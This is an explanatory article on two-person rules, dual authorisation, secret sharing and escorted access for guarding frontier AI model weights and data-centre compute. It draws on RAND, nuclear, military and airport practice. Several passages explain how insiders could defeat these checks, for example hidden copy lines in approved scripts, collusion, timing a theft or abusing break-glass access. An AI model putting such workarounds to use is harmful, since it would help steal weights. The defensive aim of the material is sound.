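# Two-person and escort controls for access to AI model weights and compute

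## What are two-person and escort controls, and what do they protect?

Two-person and escort controls are security rules that stop people from working alone and unwatched on sensitive systems. Under a two-person rule, two authorised people must be present, and each must be able to detect a wrong or unauthorised act by the other. Under an escort rule, someone without full authorisation may enter a sensitive area, or use a sensitive system, only while an authorised person accompanies and watches them. Nuclear operators, hospitals and airlines have used related double checks for decades. Security specialists now propose such rules for the companies that build the most capable AI models, to protect the models' weights and the computing equipment that holds and runs them.

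### Model weights and compute

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training software adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model performs well, and the final values hold what the model has learned. Compute means the specialised chips (accelerators), servers and facilities that developers use to train and run models.

Training is expensive. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, estimates that GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years to train (a GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year). It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models are now old, but whoever steals a newer model's weights also avoids the whole cost of training it. The thief then needs only the architecture, which is the plan of the calculations that use the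 weights, and enough compute to run the model. An engineer can memorise the architecture, and a thief might also infer it from the weights. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The developer can't monitor the stolen copy, limit its use or close the thief's account, because those controls work only on the developer's own servers.

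The developer also cannot recall a stolen copy, because anyone who holds the file can easily duplicate it and the developer has no way to count the duplicates. RAND found at least one case, and arguably two, in which a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Frontier models run to terabytes, so a transfer over the network takes time and a monitoring system may detect it. File size gives less protection if someone can carry a drive out of the building.

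Compute differs from weights in that its owner can switch off a misused server or take it back. It needs protection partly because a server must load a model's weights to run it, so a person with physical access to the server is close to the weights too. Control of the machines also allows harm other than theft. RAND's study covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay by Sella Nevo, the study's first-listed author, adds malicious modification and sabotage to the threats to guard against.

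### Who has access, and how attackers use them

A model is useful only if someone can reach it, so the weights cannot be closed off to everyone. RAND considered five settings in which weights need protection, each involving its own group of people: training, research on trained models, the company's internal use, the public service customers use over the internet, and installations where another organisation runs the model on its own premises.

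Researchers test trained models and train them further. Infrastructure engineers keep the machines running and often hold administrator rights over them. Data-centre technicians replace broken parts and may not need a password, because they handle the hardware directly. Vendors send staff to service equipment, and at the higher levels of protection RAND wants a company to secure its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners. Outside evaluators need access as well. RAND recommends that an elite external team with access to design and code attack the company's defences, which is meant to improve security but also gives more people access they could misuse.

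Few of these people need a readable copy of the weights. RAND notes that most uses do not require flexible access to the full file, and recommends software interfaces that let authorised users work with a model but make it difficult to copy. But someone still has to maintain the interface and the machine it runs on.

Everyone in these groups is an insider, meaning a person with legitimate access who could misuse it by choice, under pressure or by mistake. This includes a loyal engineer whose family someone has threatened, as well as a disgruntled engineer.

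From interviews with 32 experts and a review of the literature, RAND compiled 38 ways of getting at model weights and sorted them into nine groups. Several of the groups are matters of software and credentials, such as exploiting a flaw in a program or cracking a password. Two of them bear most directly on two-person and escort rules:

- **Unauthorised physical access** has seven entries. They include direct access to a sensitive machine, planting a portable device, evading the building's access controls, armed break-in and military takeover.
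- **Human intelligence** has five. An attacker can bribe an employee, extort one, place a candidate in a job, apply leverage to the organisation, or use access that the organisation itself has approved.

Two-person and escort controls can help against quiet attacks, many of which depend on someone being alone with a sensitive machine for a short time. For example, RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device, and plugging it in takes seconds. The controls would not stop a military takeover.

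The likelihood of such attacks is less certain. The experts largely agreed about digital attacks, but their answers varied widely on physical and human ones. RAND's feasibility scores are rough central estimates of these opinions, not counts of incidents. However, a consensus was emerging that insiders are a significant source of risk across many of the nine groups. Nevo likewise describes people as some of the most common threat vectors, through phishing, extortion and espionage.

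RAND also proposed five security levels (SL1 to SL5), based on which attackers a system can probably withstand. SL1 covers amateurs, SL2 covers most professional but opportunistic attackers, and SL3 covers cybercrime syndicates and insiders. SL4 covers most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, and SL5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable of them. RAND warns that insiders, who are first covered at SL3, are one of the biggest risks to a system that stops at SL2. At SL2, a company restricts and logs visitors to its data centres. SL3 adds approval by more than one person for sensitive interactions with the weights, and SL4 adds a ban on devices near the equipment. RAND offers these lists as benchmarks and says they are not meant as a compliance standard, though a draft standard for SL5 now exists. According to Nevo, no existing facility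 or plan can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against a determined effort by the most capable states.

### Three controls and one failed server

People often use "two-person control" loosely for several different arrangements. To see how they differ, suppose a server running a company's model fails overnight and someone has to replace it. The physical part of the job is to open the rack, pull out the dead machine with its drives, and slide in a new one. The other part happens in software, where the new machine needs a cryptographic key before it can load the weights.

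Under a two-person rule, two authorised technicians go to the rack together. Each can see what the other is doing and knows the work well enough to recognise a wrong move. If one leaves, the other stops working. A guard who cannot tell a storage drive from a power supply does not satisfy the rule, because they could not detect much.

Dual authorisation, which applies to the key, is a technical control that carries out a command only after two authorised people approve it. RAND uses the broader term "multiparty authorization" because more than two people may be required. When an engineer asks the system to release the key to the new server, nothing happens until a colleague, who may be in another city, approves the request. Software enforces this rule, so nobody can waive it out of politeness, as the two technicians at the rack could. But it governs only commands, so if a technician slips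 the old drive into a bag, no one receives a request to approve.

An escort is used when the person doing the work lacks full authorisation. For example, when a manufacturer sends a technician to repair a server under warranty, an authorised employee meets the technician at the door, stays within sight throughout and sees them out. Nobody expects the visitor to notice whether the escort is doing something improper, and a visitor who did notice might not know whom to tell. If the company also worries about the escort, it needs another authorised employee at the rack, which amounts to applying a two-person rule while a visitor is present.

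### Malice and honest mistakes

All three arrangements are meant to prevent theft and sabotage and to catch honest mistakes, such as a technician pulling out the healthy server next to the failed one or an engineer sending the key to the wrong machine. Managers tend to use one rule for both purposes, even though each favors a different design.

A check the next morning can catch a mistake in time to fix it, but it is almost useless against theft. If a colleague who took no part in the repair compares the serial numbers in the rack with the work order and finds that the wrong server is missing, the company can reconnect it after a few hours of reduced service. A competent thief leaves the rack exactly as the work order describes it, and even if the colleague finds a trace, the weights were stolen hours earlier. To stop a theft, the second person has to be there during the work or approve it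 beforehand.

A thief can also choose when to act. An honest mistake is as likely to happen while the partner is attentive as while they are on the phone, but someone who plans to copy a drive will wait for the phone call or arrange to work with the most trusting colleague on the shift. The company can normally count on the second person's good faith when it is guarding against mistakes, but to guard against malice it has to allow for the possibility that the two will collude. That is a reason to vary who works with whom, though a settled pair who know the equipment might be just as good at catching mistakes.

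The line between mistakes and malicious acts is not always clear. If a technician ships a failed drive to a recycler without wiping the weights from it, the loss may be as permanent as a theft, even though nobody meant any harm. Such mistakes need a check before the drive leaves the building, just as malicious acts do.

### Concurrent and independent verification

Nuclear operations have long distinguished between checking during the work and checking afterwards. The US Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1993), written for the contractors that run its facilities, provides a term for each. In independent verification, "a separate qualified person" checks that an operation or the position of a component conforms to established criteria. In concurrent dual verification, the verifier observes or confirms the operation as it happens.

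The Department of Energy prefers independent verification where possible, because two operators are unlikely to make the same error independently. This benefit depends on the second person not being influenced by the first. A verifier who watches an operator read the procedure, check the label, turn the valve and tick the box will naturally assume that the operator did it correctly, although the operator may have misread the label. This leads to assumed verification, where nobody makes the check because each person believes the other has made it. The guide's remedy is to separate the two people by time and distance. The verifier comes later, works through the procedure afresh, reads the label and tests the valve. A verifier who finds a discrepancy leaves the valve alone and calls a supervisor, since the mistake could just as well be the verifier's own.

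Some work does not allow this. A throttled valve has to stay partly open, and operators often set it by closing it fully and then counting a certain number of turns back. A verifier who later repeated the count would wipe out the original setting and so verify nothing. If the valve stem is marked, the verifier can check the setting by looking. Without marks, the Department of Energy prefers to have both people present while one of them sets the valve. Similarly, the bolts on an equipment cover must be tightened to a specific torque in a specific sequence, or the cover may be damaged. The finished cover does not show the sequence, so somebody has to watch the operator tighten the bolts.

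Even then, the Department of Energy tries to keep the two people's work somewhat independent. The operator and the verifier each identify the component on their own and agree on the action, and then the operator acts while the verifier observes. They should interact as little as possible. Where the task is a calculation, two people can each do all of it separately. The department ordered this for the estimated position of the control rods before a reactor starts up, after at least two incidents in which an error went unnoticed until startup was under way.

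The Department of Energy last amended the verification guide in December 1998, reaffirmed it in 2001 and now lists it as archived. A 2019 handbook replaced a companion volume, the department's *Guide to Good Practices for Control of Equipment and System Status* (1993), and probably replaced the verification guide as well. But the department's *Conduct of Operations* (2026), an order of 5 August 2026 that applies to its nuclear facilities, keeps both of the verification guide's definitions almost word for word. It also keeps the preference for independent verification. Operators must specify which situations require independent verification, but they need only list the situations, "if any", that allow concurrent dual verification.

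An AI company could not adopt that preference for later checks wholesale, because the nuclear definitions address error and not theft. When technicians replace a failed server, a later check by someone who wasn't involved is the better way to find out whether they replaced the right machine. But a later check of the rack can't show whether the old drive went straight to the shredder or spent ten minutes in somebody's laptop first, because the empty slot looks the same either way. A second person has to follow the drive there. Two-person and escort rules against theft therefore have to rely on concurrent checks, which have the weakness the department saw in watching, that the watcher tends to believe what they are seeing is correct.

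## How does a two-person rule work, in a room and in software?

The US nuclear forces have some of the most detailed rules for watching a colleague at work, which they call the two-person concept. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) requires that no one acting alone be able to "perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" on a nuclear weapon, a weapon system or a certified critical component. The rule covers both mistakes and malice, whereas the Department of Energy's checks on valves and bolts deal with mistakes.

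### What makes a valid pair

Both people must be authorised, understand the safety and security rules for the work, and be able to recognise a wrong step by the other. Each must stay where they can see what the other is doing. The Air Force also requires both to have been designated for that particular task.

A pair is therefore valid only for a specific task. Two data-centre technicians who have replaced hundreds of drives make a good pair for replacing another. But if the job is to load new firmware (the software built into a piece of hardware) and only one of them has ever done it, the other can't effectively check the work, even though both are on the access list.

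Knowledge can also disqualify someone from a two-person team. The Department of Defense bars people with "Sigma 14" access, which covers information about how someone might deliberately set off a nuclear weapon without authorisation, from any two-person team that could reach one. This keeps people with that knowledge away from the weapons. An AI company could similarly keep engineers who know the weak points of its key system off the teams that enter the server room. In a small company, though, those engineers may be the only people who can make repairs.

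The U.S. Air Force calls an area where nobody may be alone a no-lone zone. It is a violation if a lone person there has the opportunity to tamper with or damage a weapon or critical component, even if they touch nothing (U.S. Air Force, 2013). This makes the rule much easier to enforce, because an inspector has to establish only where people were, not what they did or intended. In a server room, for example, cameras might show that a technician spent four minutes alone at an open rack, even if nothing shows whether they copied a drive.

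In a team of three or more, one member may be out of sight for a while, as long as they couldn't affect the weapon from where they are. If a team has only two members and one goes to fetch a tool, the other has to leave the zone too.

The Air Force lets a team break the rule when an emergency immediately threatens people's safety or the security of a weapon. War plan exercises do not count as emergencies.

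These details come from the 2013 instruction. The Air Force has since merged it with four others into *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (U.S. Air Force, 2020), which was amended in April 2022. The Department of Defense's corresponding manual for all the services (2014) replaced one from 1996 and received its fourth change in May 2021.

### The Minuteman launch sequence

The best-known use of the two-person concept is the launch of a Minuteman, a US land-based nuclear missile. Two officers control a group of missiles from an underground capsule some miles from the silos. Former crew members have publicly described the classic launch sequence, but the Air Force has since changed the consoles and keeps some details secret.

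1. A coded order arrives. Each officer copies it down and decodes it separately, and then the two compare their results.
2. If the results agree, the officers open a steel safe with two padlocks. Each of them knows the combination to only one padlock.
3. They take out the launch keys and a sealed code, break the seal, and compare the code with the one in the order. A match shows that the order is genuine.
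4. They enter an unlock code that came with the order, without which the missiles will not accept a launch command.
5. Each officer puts a key in a separate switch. The switches are too far apart for one person to reach both, and the officers must turn their keys together and hold them there.
6. Normally, nothing launches until a second crew in another capsule has done the same.

The padlocks stop one officer from getting the keys alone, and the distance between the switches stops one officer from using both. Neither would help if both officers misread the order, so the officers also compare their results. The comparisons work only because each officer decodes the order before hearing the other's result.

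Pedersen's *Two-Person Control* (2017), a history published by the US weapons laboratory Sandia, distinguishes engineered controls from human ones. Engineered controls are hardware or software that make the rule hard to get around, such as a safe with two locks. Human controls are procedures that work only if people follow them. The missile launch sequence needs both kinds, and even the engineered controls depend partly on behaviour. An officer who tells a colleague their padlock combination lets that colleague open the safe alone, with no visible change to the safe. Pedersen also found that two-person control began as a way to protect money, well before it was applied to missiles.

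### Two-person integrity for keys and documents

US rules for secure communications apply a similar control, called two-person integrity, to the most highly classified cryptographic keys. Custodians lock the key material in a container with two combination locks, and nobody may know both combinations. While the material is out of the container, two authorised people must stay with it, and each must be able to recognise an incorrect procedure.

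A thief can steal a cryptographic key by copying it, just as with model weights. A routine count would reveal a missing warhead but not a copied key, because the original key is still in the safe. The second person therefore has to be present the whole time the key is accessible.

The US Army once applied the same principle to documents. John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer, sold cryptographic keys to the Soviet Union for years before his arrest in 1985. The Defense Department then set up the Stilwell Commission to review its security. The U.S. Army's *AR 380-5 Department of the Army Information Security Program* incorporated the department's 1986 security rules, including the commission's approved recommendations. *AR 380-5 Chapter VII Access, Dissemination, and Accountability* barred employees from working alone where Top Secret information was in use or within their reach.

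The Army's version was looser than a no-lone zone. It did not apply when one employee was alone "for brief periods during normal duty hours", which is long enough to photograph a document. The most senior officials could waive the rule permanently for an office where it could not work. Any general could waive it temporarily in a last-minute emergency. If an office kept asking for temporary waivers, the Army took this as a sign that the office might need a permanent one.

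The U.S. Army dropped two-person integrity as an Army-wide requirement in its *Department of the Army Information Security Program* (2000) and left each command to decide whether to use it. The Army gave no reason for the change, but in the same paragraph it reminded commanders that disclosing Top Secret information can cause exceptionally grave damage and advised them to consider keeping the rule.

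Cost is the most likely explanation. Six years earlier, in the chapter *Physical, Technical, and Procedural Security* of its 1994 report, the US Joint Security Commission had found much of the government's physical security inside the United States excessive. It noted with approval that the Director of Central Intelligence, who then headed the US intelligence agencies, had recently dropped the two-person rule and that this had saved manpower on some contracts. The military's special access programmes, which guard especially sensitive projects, still enforced the rule. The Department of Defense's *Information Security Program* (1997) then cancelled the 1986 rules that the Army's requirement had come from, so the Army may simply have been following the rest of the government.

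However, the commission also found that cleared insiders were involved in the great majority of past compromises, and it knew of no documented case of a foreign agent breaking into a classified area inside the country. This evidence seems to support cutting back on locks and alarms more than dropping a rule aimed at insiders.

The Army kept one two-person requirement in 2000, for destroying Top Secret material, probably because nobody can inspect a document after it has been shredded. Discarded drives pose the same problem. The contents list of the U.S. Army's *Army Information Security Program* (2022) no longer lists a paragraph on two-person integrity.

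Top Secret papers were spread over many offices, and keeping two people in each was expensive. An AI company would have far fewer places to staff if it kept readable weights in a few racks.

### The software workflow

In software, the second person usually approves the act beforehand instead of watching it. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) outlined the basic pattern for AI developers, in which nobody has permanent access to critical systems. An employee who needs access asks a coworker for it, gives a business reason and gets it for a limited time.

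*Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) gives a fuller specification. It was written for cases where several people must approve a risky action before an AI agent takes it, but the same steps apply when an engineer makes the request. It is an individual's draft posted with the body that develops internet standards, not a standard itself. Only the team that built it has tested it so far.

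Take again the server that failed overnight. An engineer now needs to release the key to its replacement, server 14.

**Request.** The engineer states the command, the target, how long they need access and why. The reason should refer to something a colleague can look up, such as the alert for the failed server. "Maintenance" is a weak reason because it would fit any request.

The system has to make sure that the approver and the requester are different people, and comparing user names is not enough. Under Schrock's rules, an approver must be on the list for this kind of action and cannot be the person who started it. Each approver signs with a key held on their own device, and the system rejects two approvals made with the same key, even under different names. Otherwise, an engineer who had enrolled one phone under two accounts could approve their own request.

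An approval is valid only for the exact command the approver signed. The signature covers a hash of the command, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. If the engineer later changes "server 14" to "server 41", the fingerprint won't match and the system rejects the command. The signature also covers the approval policy in force, so nobody can collect signatures under a lax policy and use them under a strict one.

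Schrock sets a default limit of 15 minutes between the first signature and any later one, so that nobody can use an old approval to complete a request. The access itself needs a separate time limit.

When an approval expires, the system has to close any open session as well as refuse new ones. Otherwise, an engineer approved for ten minutes of access could stay connected all night. An approval for one key release should also work only once.

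**Log.** The system records the request, the approvals, the command that ran and its result. It should store the record where neither the engineer nor the approver can edit it, ideally under another team's control.

Schrock's design is also "fail-closed". If a signature is missing, a policy is unreadable or any check fails, the system treats the action as unapproved. This protects better against theft, but a fault in the approval system can lock everyone out.

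### Emergency access

A company that must not be locked out needs an emergency way in, often called break-glass access after the glass over a fire alarm. Typically, the company seals away a powerful credential that works without the normal approval. Using the credential alerts people outside the team, someone reviews the use soon afterwards, and the company replaces the credential so that nobody can use it again.

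If one person can use emergency access, a thief could wait for an emergency or cause one. An alarm helps, but people may respond only after the weights have been stolen. A company can reduce this risk by requiring two people from an on-call group for emergency access as well. It could still let one person shut down a server or revoke a key at any time, because this doesn't expose the weights, although a saboteur could abuse it.

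The Air Force does not let crews treat an exercise as an emergency, and a company could likewise refuse emergency access for drills and deadlines. The Army required security managers to record every temporary waiver, and a company could do the same for each use of emergency access. If a team uses emergency access every week, its normal approval process is probably too slow, and the company should speed up that process rather than let emergency access become routine.

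### Approving a description

An approver who sees only a description of a command can't check what the command actually does. Suppose an engineer's request reads "load the key on the replacement server". The script does that, but one line near the end also copies the key to the engineer's own folder. A colleague who sees only the request finds it reasonable and approves it without knowing about the copy.

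The protection an approval gives depends on what the system binds it to. If the system binds the approval only to the description, the engineer can run anything. If it binds the approval to the script's name, the engineer can edit the script afterward. Binding the approval to a hash of the script's contents blocks later edits, but not the malicious line that was there from the start. To catch that line, the colleague would have to read and understand the whole script in the middle of the night.

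One solution is to give approvers less to read. The company can write and review a small command in advance, such as "release key K to server S for M minutes", so the approver only has to check three values. The system should fill in as much of the request as it can from its own records, since a requester who types "server 14 is the replacement" may be wrong or lying.

This doesn't work for an open command line. An engineer who asks for an hour of administrator access hasn't typed any commands yet, so a colleague can approve only the engineer's access for that hour, not specific commands. A two-person check on the work itself would require someone to watch the session live.

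Schrock cautions that a valid set of signed approvals doesn't prove that the approvers understood the action, that they approved it voluntarily, or that the action ran.

Even the order of approvals is hard to establish. In earlier drafts, each approver signed a fingerprint of the previous approver's document without its signature, so anyone could prepare all the documents in advance. A manager who was supposed to sign after a specialist's review could sign first, and the finished record would look correct. In the September 2026 version, each approver signs a fingerprint of the previous approver's completed signature, so the manager must wait for the specialist, though this doesn't prove that the manager read anything the specialist wrote.

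### Splitting a key between people

An approval system is a program, and whoever can change the program can remove the check. Secret sharing avoids this by dividing the key itself, so no single person has enough information to use it.

Giving two people half a key each is a crude way to split it, because either of them can then guess the whole key much more easily. If two people each know two digits of a four-digit safe code, either of them needs at most 100 guesses to open the safe instead of 10,000. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method in 1979. It uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through one point.

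Suppose the secret is the number 5, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The calculation is modulo 17, which means that after each step we divide by 17 and keep only the remainder. A trusted dealer picks a random slope from 0 to 16, in this case 3, and uses the line

f(x) = 5 + 3x (modulo 17).

The secret is the value of the line at x = 0. The first person gets f(1) = 8, the second gets f(2) = 11 and the third gets f(3) = 14.

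The first and second people can recover the secret from the slope, which is 11 − 8 = 3. The secret is the value at zero, 8 − 3 = 5. If the second person is away, the first and third can recover it instead. Their shares differ by 14 − 8 = 6 over two steps, so the slope is again 3 and the secret is again 5.

Now suppose the first person tries alone. They know that the line passes through 8 at x = 1, but they don't know the slope. For any secret they guess, there is exactly one slope that fits:

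| Guessed secret | Slope that fits | Share 1 | Share 2 would be | Share 3 would be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 7 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| 12 | 13 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 16 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 9 |

The same is true of the other 13 possible secrets. Because the dealer chose the slope at random, seeing one share leaves all 17 exactly as likely as before, however much computing power the holder has. The dealer has to allow a slope of 0, because otherwise the first person could rule out 8 as the secret. Real systems work the same way with much larger numbers.

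### When the key becomes whole again

Splitting a key into shares protects it only until somebody puts the shares together. If two people type their shares into one engineer's laptop, the laptop calculates the key and holds it in memory. The engineer, or anyone who has broken into the laptop, can then copy the key and use it alone, as often as they like, and the other shareholders have no way of noticing. The same problem exists at the start, because the dealer who creates the shares knows the whole key.

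A hardware security module avoids this by generating the key inside a tamper-resistant device and keeping it there. The module uses the key on request and returns the result without releasing the key in readable form. The people who control the module can each hold a smart card with a share, and the module carries out a sensitive operation only when enough of them have presented their cards.

A two-person rule on the module protects the key better than it protects the weights. If the module decrypts the weights and passes them to an ordinary server, an administrator of that server can copy them without access to the key. The server therefore needs its own controls as well.

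Threshold signing goes further and never assembles the key. Each person uses their own share to produce a partial signature, and a computer combines these into a complete signature. In a simplified example with the numbers above, signing a message means multiplying it by the key, modulo 17. If the message is 4, signing with the whole key would give 5 × 4 = 20, which is 3 modulo 17.

The first person instead multiplies their share by the message and gets 8 × 4 = 32, which leaves 15. The second gets 11 × 4 = 44, which leaves 10. On this line, the value at zero is always twice the first person's value minus the second's, so the computer calculates 2 × 15 − 10 = 20, which leaves 3. This is the correct signature, and nobody has calculated the key. The toy version is not secure, since anyone could divide the signature, 3, by the message, 4 (modulo 17), and get the key, 5. Real schemes replace the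 multiplication with an operation that nobody knows how to reverse in practice. The participants can also create their shares jointly, so that no dealer ever knows the secret.

In Schrock's proposal, each person signs a separate approval, so the record shows who signed, but security depends on a program that counts the signatures correctly. Threshold signing instead enforces the required number of signers mathematically. However, in many threshold schemes the finished signature looks the same whichever two people made it, so the company needs another record of who took part.

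### What each kind of second person can detect

A colleague at the rack and an approver at a screen see different things:

| Event | Colleague at the rack | Remote approver |
|---|---|---|
| A technician pockets a drive or plugs in a hidden device | Can see it, if they are looking | Sees nothing |
| A technician pulls out the wrong server | Can catch it by reading the label separately | Sees nothing until an alert arrives |
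| An engineer names the wrong server in a command | Can catch it only by reading the screen | Can catch it, if the system shows the exact command |
| An engineer changes a command after approval | Unlikely to notice | Doesn't need to notice, because the system refuses it |
| One person uses two people's accounts | Obvious, because there is only one person | Depends on how well the system checks identity |

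Replacing a server involves both physical access and a key release, so it needs a second person for each. If the two technicians at the rack can approve the key release for each other, two people control the entire job. A thief at the rack has more people to deceive or recruit when the approvers are elsewhere and belong to another team.

Pedersen describes a case that gives reason to doubt that physical presence is the better protection when someone is acting under threat, even though a colleague could notice that they are frightened. In December 2004, criminals in Northern Ireland kidnapped relatives of two Northern Bank officials in Belfast who both had keys to the vault. The two men went to work the next day as instructed, stayed until the bank closed at six, and let the robbers in once their colleagues had gone. The robbers took £26.5 million over the next two hours.

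## How does escorted access work?

A two-person rule needs two authorised people, but some data centre work requires people who aren't authorised, such as a manufacturer's technician, an electrician or an outside auditor. A company escorts these people instead of clearing them all for unescorted access, because clearing them would give many more people access that they rarely use.

### A visit from request to exit

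Suppose a manufacturer's technician has to replace a faulty power supply in a server that runs a company's model. First, an employee, called the sponsor, requests the visit and explains why it is necessary. The request should name the server, the part and the expected duration, so that the escort can check the work against it. *Synthesis of Escort Privileges and Escorting Practices* (Quinn, Williams and Germolus, 2021), a study of escorting at US airports and a few other secure sites, describes a hospital where vendors submit their documents 48 hours ahead and the vendor's employer has to confirm a background check.

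Staff at the entrance check the technician's identity document and issue a temporary pass. A federal security adviser told Quinn and colleagues that the pass should carry a photograph so that nobody else can use it.

The visitor then gets a briefing. At SLAC, a US physics laboratory, the *Escorted Access Authorization Procedures* (2017) require that visitors to controlled areas get a safety briefing that covers radiation, and that staff record that it took place. A data centre's briefing would cover where the technician may go, what they may touch, and the escort's right to stop the work.

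The technician then declares any tools, spare parts and electronic devices. Staff list these and hold whatever the job doesn't require. For a power supply repair, that includes the technician's phone and laptop. If a different repair needs a laptop, the company can lend one. The escort can see from the list which devices to expect, and staff can check it again when the technician leaves.

One large airport has an extra check at the door to stop visitors from simply following someone through. The visitor holds the pass up to a camera, and whoever is monitoring the camera confirms that an authorised badge holder is there too.

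Inside, the escort watches the technician until the job is finished or another escort takes over. At SLAC, the visitor's point of contact is responsible for ensuring that a qualified escort is with the visitor at all times, so there can be no gap between escorts. The second escort should arrive before the first leaves, and should hear what the technician has done, what remains and which devices are in the room. If nobody can take over, the technician has to stop work and leave with the escort.

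On the way out, staff compare the technician's belongings with the list, make sure only the old power supply is leaving the building, and take back the pass. One medium-sized airport suspends the escort's access if the pass is still missing the next morning, which gives the escort a personal reason to see the visit through.

The visitor log should record who came, who escorted them, when they entered and left, what they brought and what they did. Under the University of Illinois' *Technology Services Data Center Access Policies and Procedures*, a manager collects the log every month and compares it with the calendar of events and the electronic door records. This comparison would reveal a door opened for an unlogged visit, though perhaps weeks later.

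### What an escort needs

An escort needs to see the visitor's hands as well as the visitor. Most of the airports in the study limit a group to the number of people an escort can keep within "sight and sound". One set of rules adds that the escort can't be on the other side of a door or an aircraft. Some airports tried a fixed maximum distance, such as 30 feet, but found it hard to apply across different areas. A fixed distance would work badly in a data centre too. A row of racks may hide a technician who is only one aisle away, and an escort 30 feet down the technician's own aisle can see the technician but not the small device they are plugging in.

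The escort also needs the authority to stop the work. SLAC expects escorts to prevent visitors from doing work that requires an authorisation they don't have, and the University of Illinois requires visitors to leave when asked. This authority is harder to use when a server is down and the visitor is the only person who can repair it. A junior escort may hesitate to prolong the outage over a vague suspicion, so managers should tell escorts beforehand that they will support anyone who stops a job and turns out to be wrong.

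Technical knowledge also matters, but an escort doesn't need to be able to do the repair. For example, an escort who has never replaced a power supply can learn that the job involves no data cable, and can then stop a technician who connects one.

The escort should have no other task. An engineer who answers support tickets while escorting a technician misses some of what the technician does. Even without another task, people lose attention when they watch for a long time.

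### What written rules require

GCSB's *Escorting Uncleared Personnel* (2025) forms part of the security manual that New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the Government Communications Security Bureau, issues for government systems. Dartmouth College's *Data Center Visitor Management Policy* is a much shorter document for a US college. Together with the SLAC and Illinois rules, they show how differently organisations define an escort's duties:

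| Organisation | Where the escort must be | Main records |
|---|---|---|
| GCSB (Top Secret areas) | With the visitor, and should supervise carefully | Name, organisation, contact details, times in and out |
| SLAC | In visual contact at all times | Badge issued, briefing completed |
| University of Illinois | With the visitor at all times | Supervised sign-in and sign-out, monthly review |
| Dartmouth College | In the same space or an adjacent room | Sign-in before entry |

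GCSB requires agencies to escort and log every visitor to a Top Secret area, and the escort must be on the list of people who may enter alone. It only recommends that visitors be supervised carefully so that they don't see information above their clearance or outside what they need to know. An agency could therefore meet the requirements with an escort who pays little attention.

Dartmouth College holds escorts responsible for their visitors' actions but lets them wait in an adjacent room, where they may not see what a vendor's technician is doing. Its rule for school tours is stricter and requires an employee to stay with the group at all times. That makes sense if the main worry is that a visitor will accidentally switch off equipment. A company trying to prevent theft would need to watch the technician more closely than the tour, because the technician has tools and a reason to open the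 machine.

SLAC wrote its rule to protect visitors from hazards, not to protect secrets, but its requirement of constant visual contact is the clearest of the four. The laboratory also bars people without the required training from radiation areas, even with an escort. An AI company could similarly close the rooms that hold readable weights to all visitors. Its own staff would remove the drives from a faulty server and wheel the machine to a repair room, where the technician could work on it.

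None of the four documents requires visitors to declare their tools, forbids escorts from doing other work, or provides for a search at the exit. They also choose escorts by access rights and don't require them to understand the visitor's job. At Illinois, for example, people must complete training that covers the fire-suppression system before they get general access. The draft SL5 standard for AI developers also has an escort rule.

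### Escorts at 25 airports

Airports have far more experience with escorts than AI companies do. Quinn and colleagues reviewed the existing guidance, found little about escorting specifically, and then interviewed staff at 25 US airports (ten large hubs, six medium, six small and three smaller still). Most interviewees ran the airports or their security, and many supplied rules, forms and visitor logs. The study describes what airports do and which problems they report. It doesn't measure how often escorts miss something, and the interviewees had some reason to make their own programmes look good.

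Under federal rules, anyone who wants to enter an airport's restricted areas alone must pass a criminal record check, but an escorted visitor doesn't have to. Large hub airports estimated that they escort tens of thousands of people a year. The most common reasons for escorts were construction, maintenance and vending.

Airports vary widely in how many employees they allow to escort others. Of the 22 that gave figures, one very small airport let 65 of its 650 badge holders escort, while another let all 800 do so. The largest let 7,500 of its 50,000 badge holders escort, but an airport with 20,000 let 18,000. The median airport allowed half of its badge holders to escort. Giving many people escort rights removes much of the benefit of a short access list, because each escort can admit people who are not on it.

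The number of visitors per escort varies too. Most of the airports set a maximum, and the average and median limits were both five. The federal adviser recommended no more than five or six. A defence contractor allowed ten adults on business, or six visitors if they were minors or foreign nationals, and SLAC allows 20 on a tour. Quinn and colleagues don't cite any test supporting these numbers. An escort might be able to watch five people walking down a corridor, but not five technicians working at separate open racks. For work on machines that hold weights, one visitor per escort is a safer limit.

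The most serious problem airports reported was companies using escorts to avoid background checks. One large hub that had allowed unlimited escorted visits found that companies were repeatedly bringing in the same people, including day labourers on construction projects, without applying for badges. These workers had regular access to restricted areas without background checks. The airport now allows each person five escorted visits in 365 days. A sixth requires an exemption from security management, and the security department audits compliance every quarter.

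About half of the airports had some limit of this kind, but several couldn't enforce it. One allowed seven visits in a lifetime, although its database kept only three years of records. Another had a 30-day limit but no effective way to track it. More than half of the airports kept no specific records of escorted people, and very few required visitors to check out. As a result, many airports couldn't have said who was still inside. One airport held the visitor's driving licence until the visit ended but then shredded the paperwork.

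Only five of the 25 airports checked the backgrounds of single-day visitors. One of the five ran its check when the office next opened, even if the visitor had already left. Another large hub built a system that takes about 35 seconds to compare each visitor with federal watch lists and the airport's own records of refused and revoked badges. The system turns away around 50 people a year whom the airport would otherwise have admitted, though this is not evidence that any of them meant harm.

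Airports also retrained escorts who broke the rules, suspended their badges or fined them. One airport's fines were $1,000 for a first violation and $3,000 from the third onwards. Some airports paid small rewards to employees who reported violations. Nearly half of the airports left some details of their escort rules, such as the maximum group size, out of the security programme that the federal regulator approves. Some feared that the regulator could discipline them for breaking a rule once it was in the programme. Others wanted flexibility or had to keep the programme's contents confidential.

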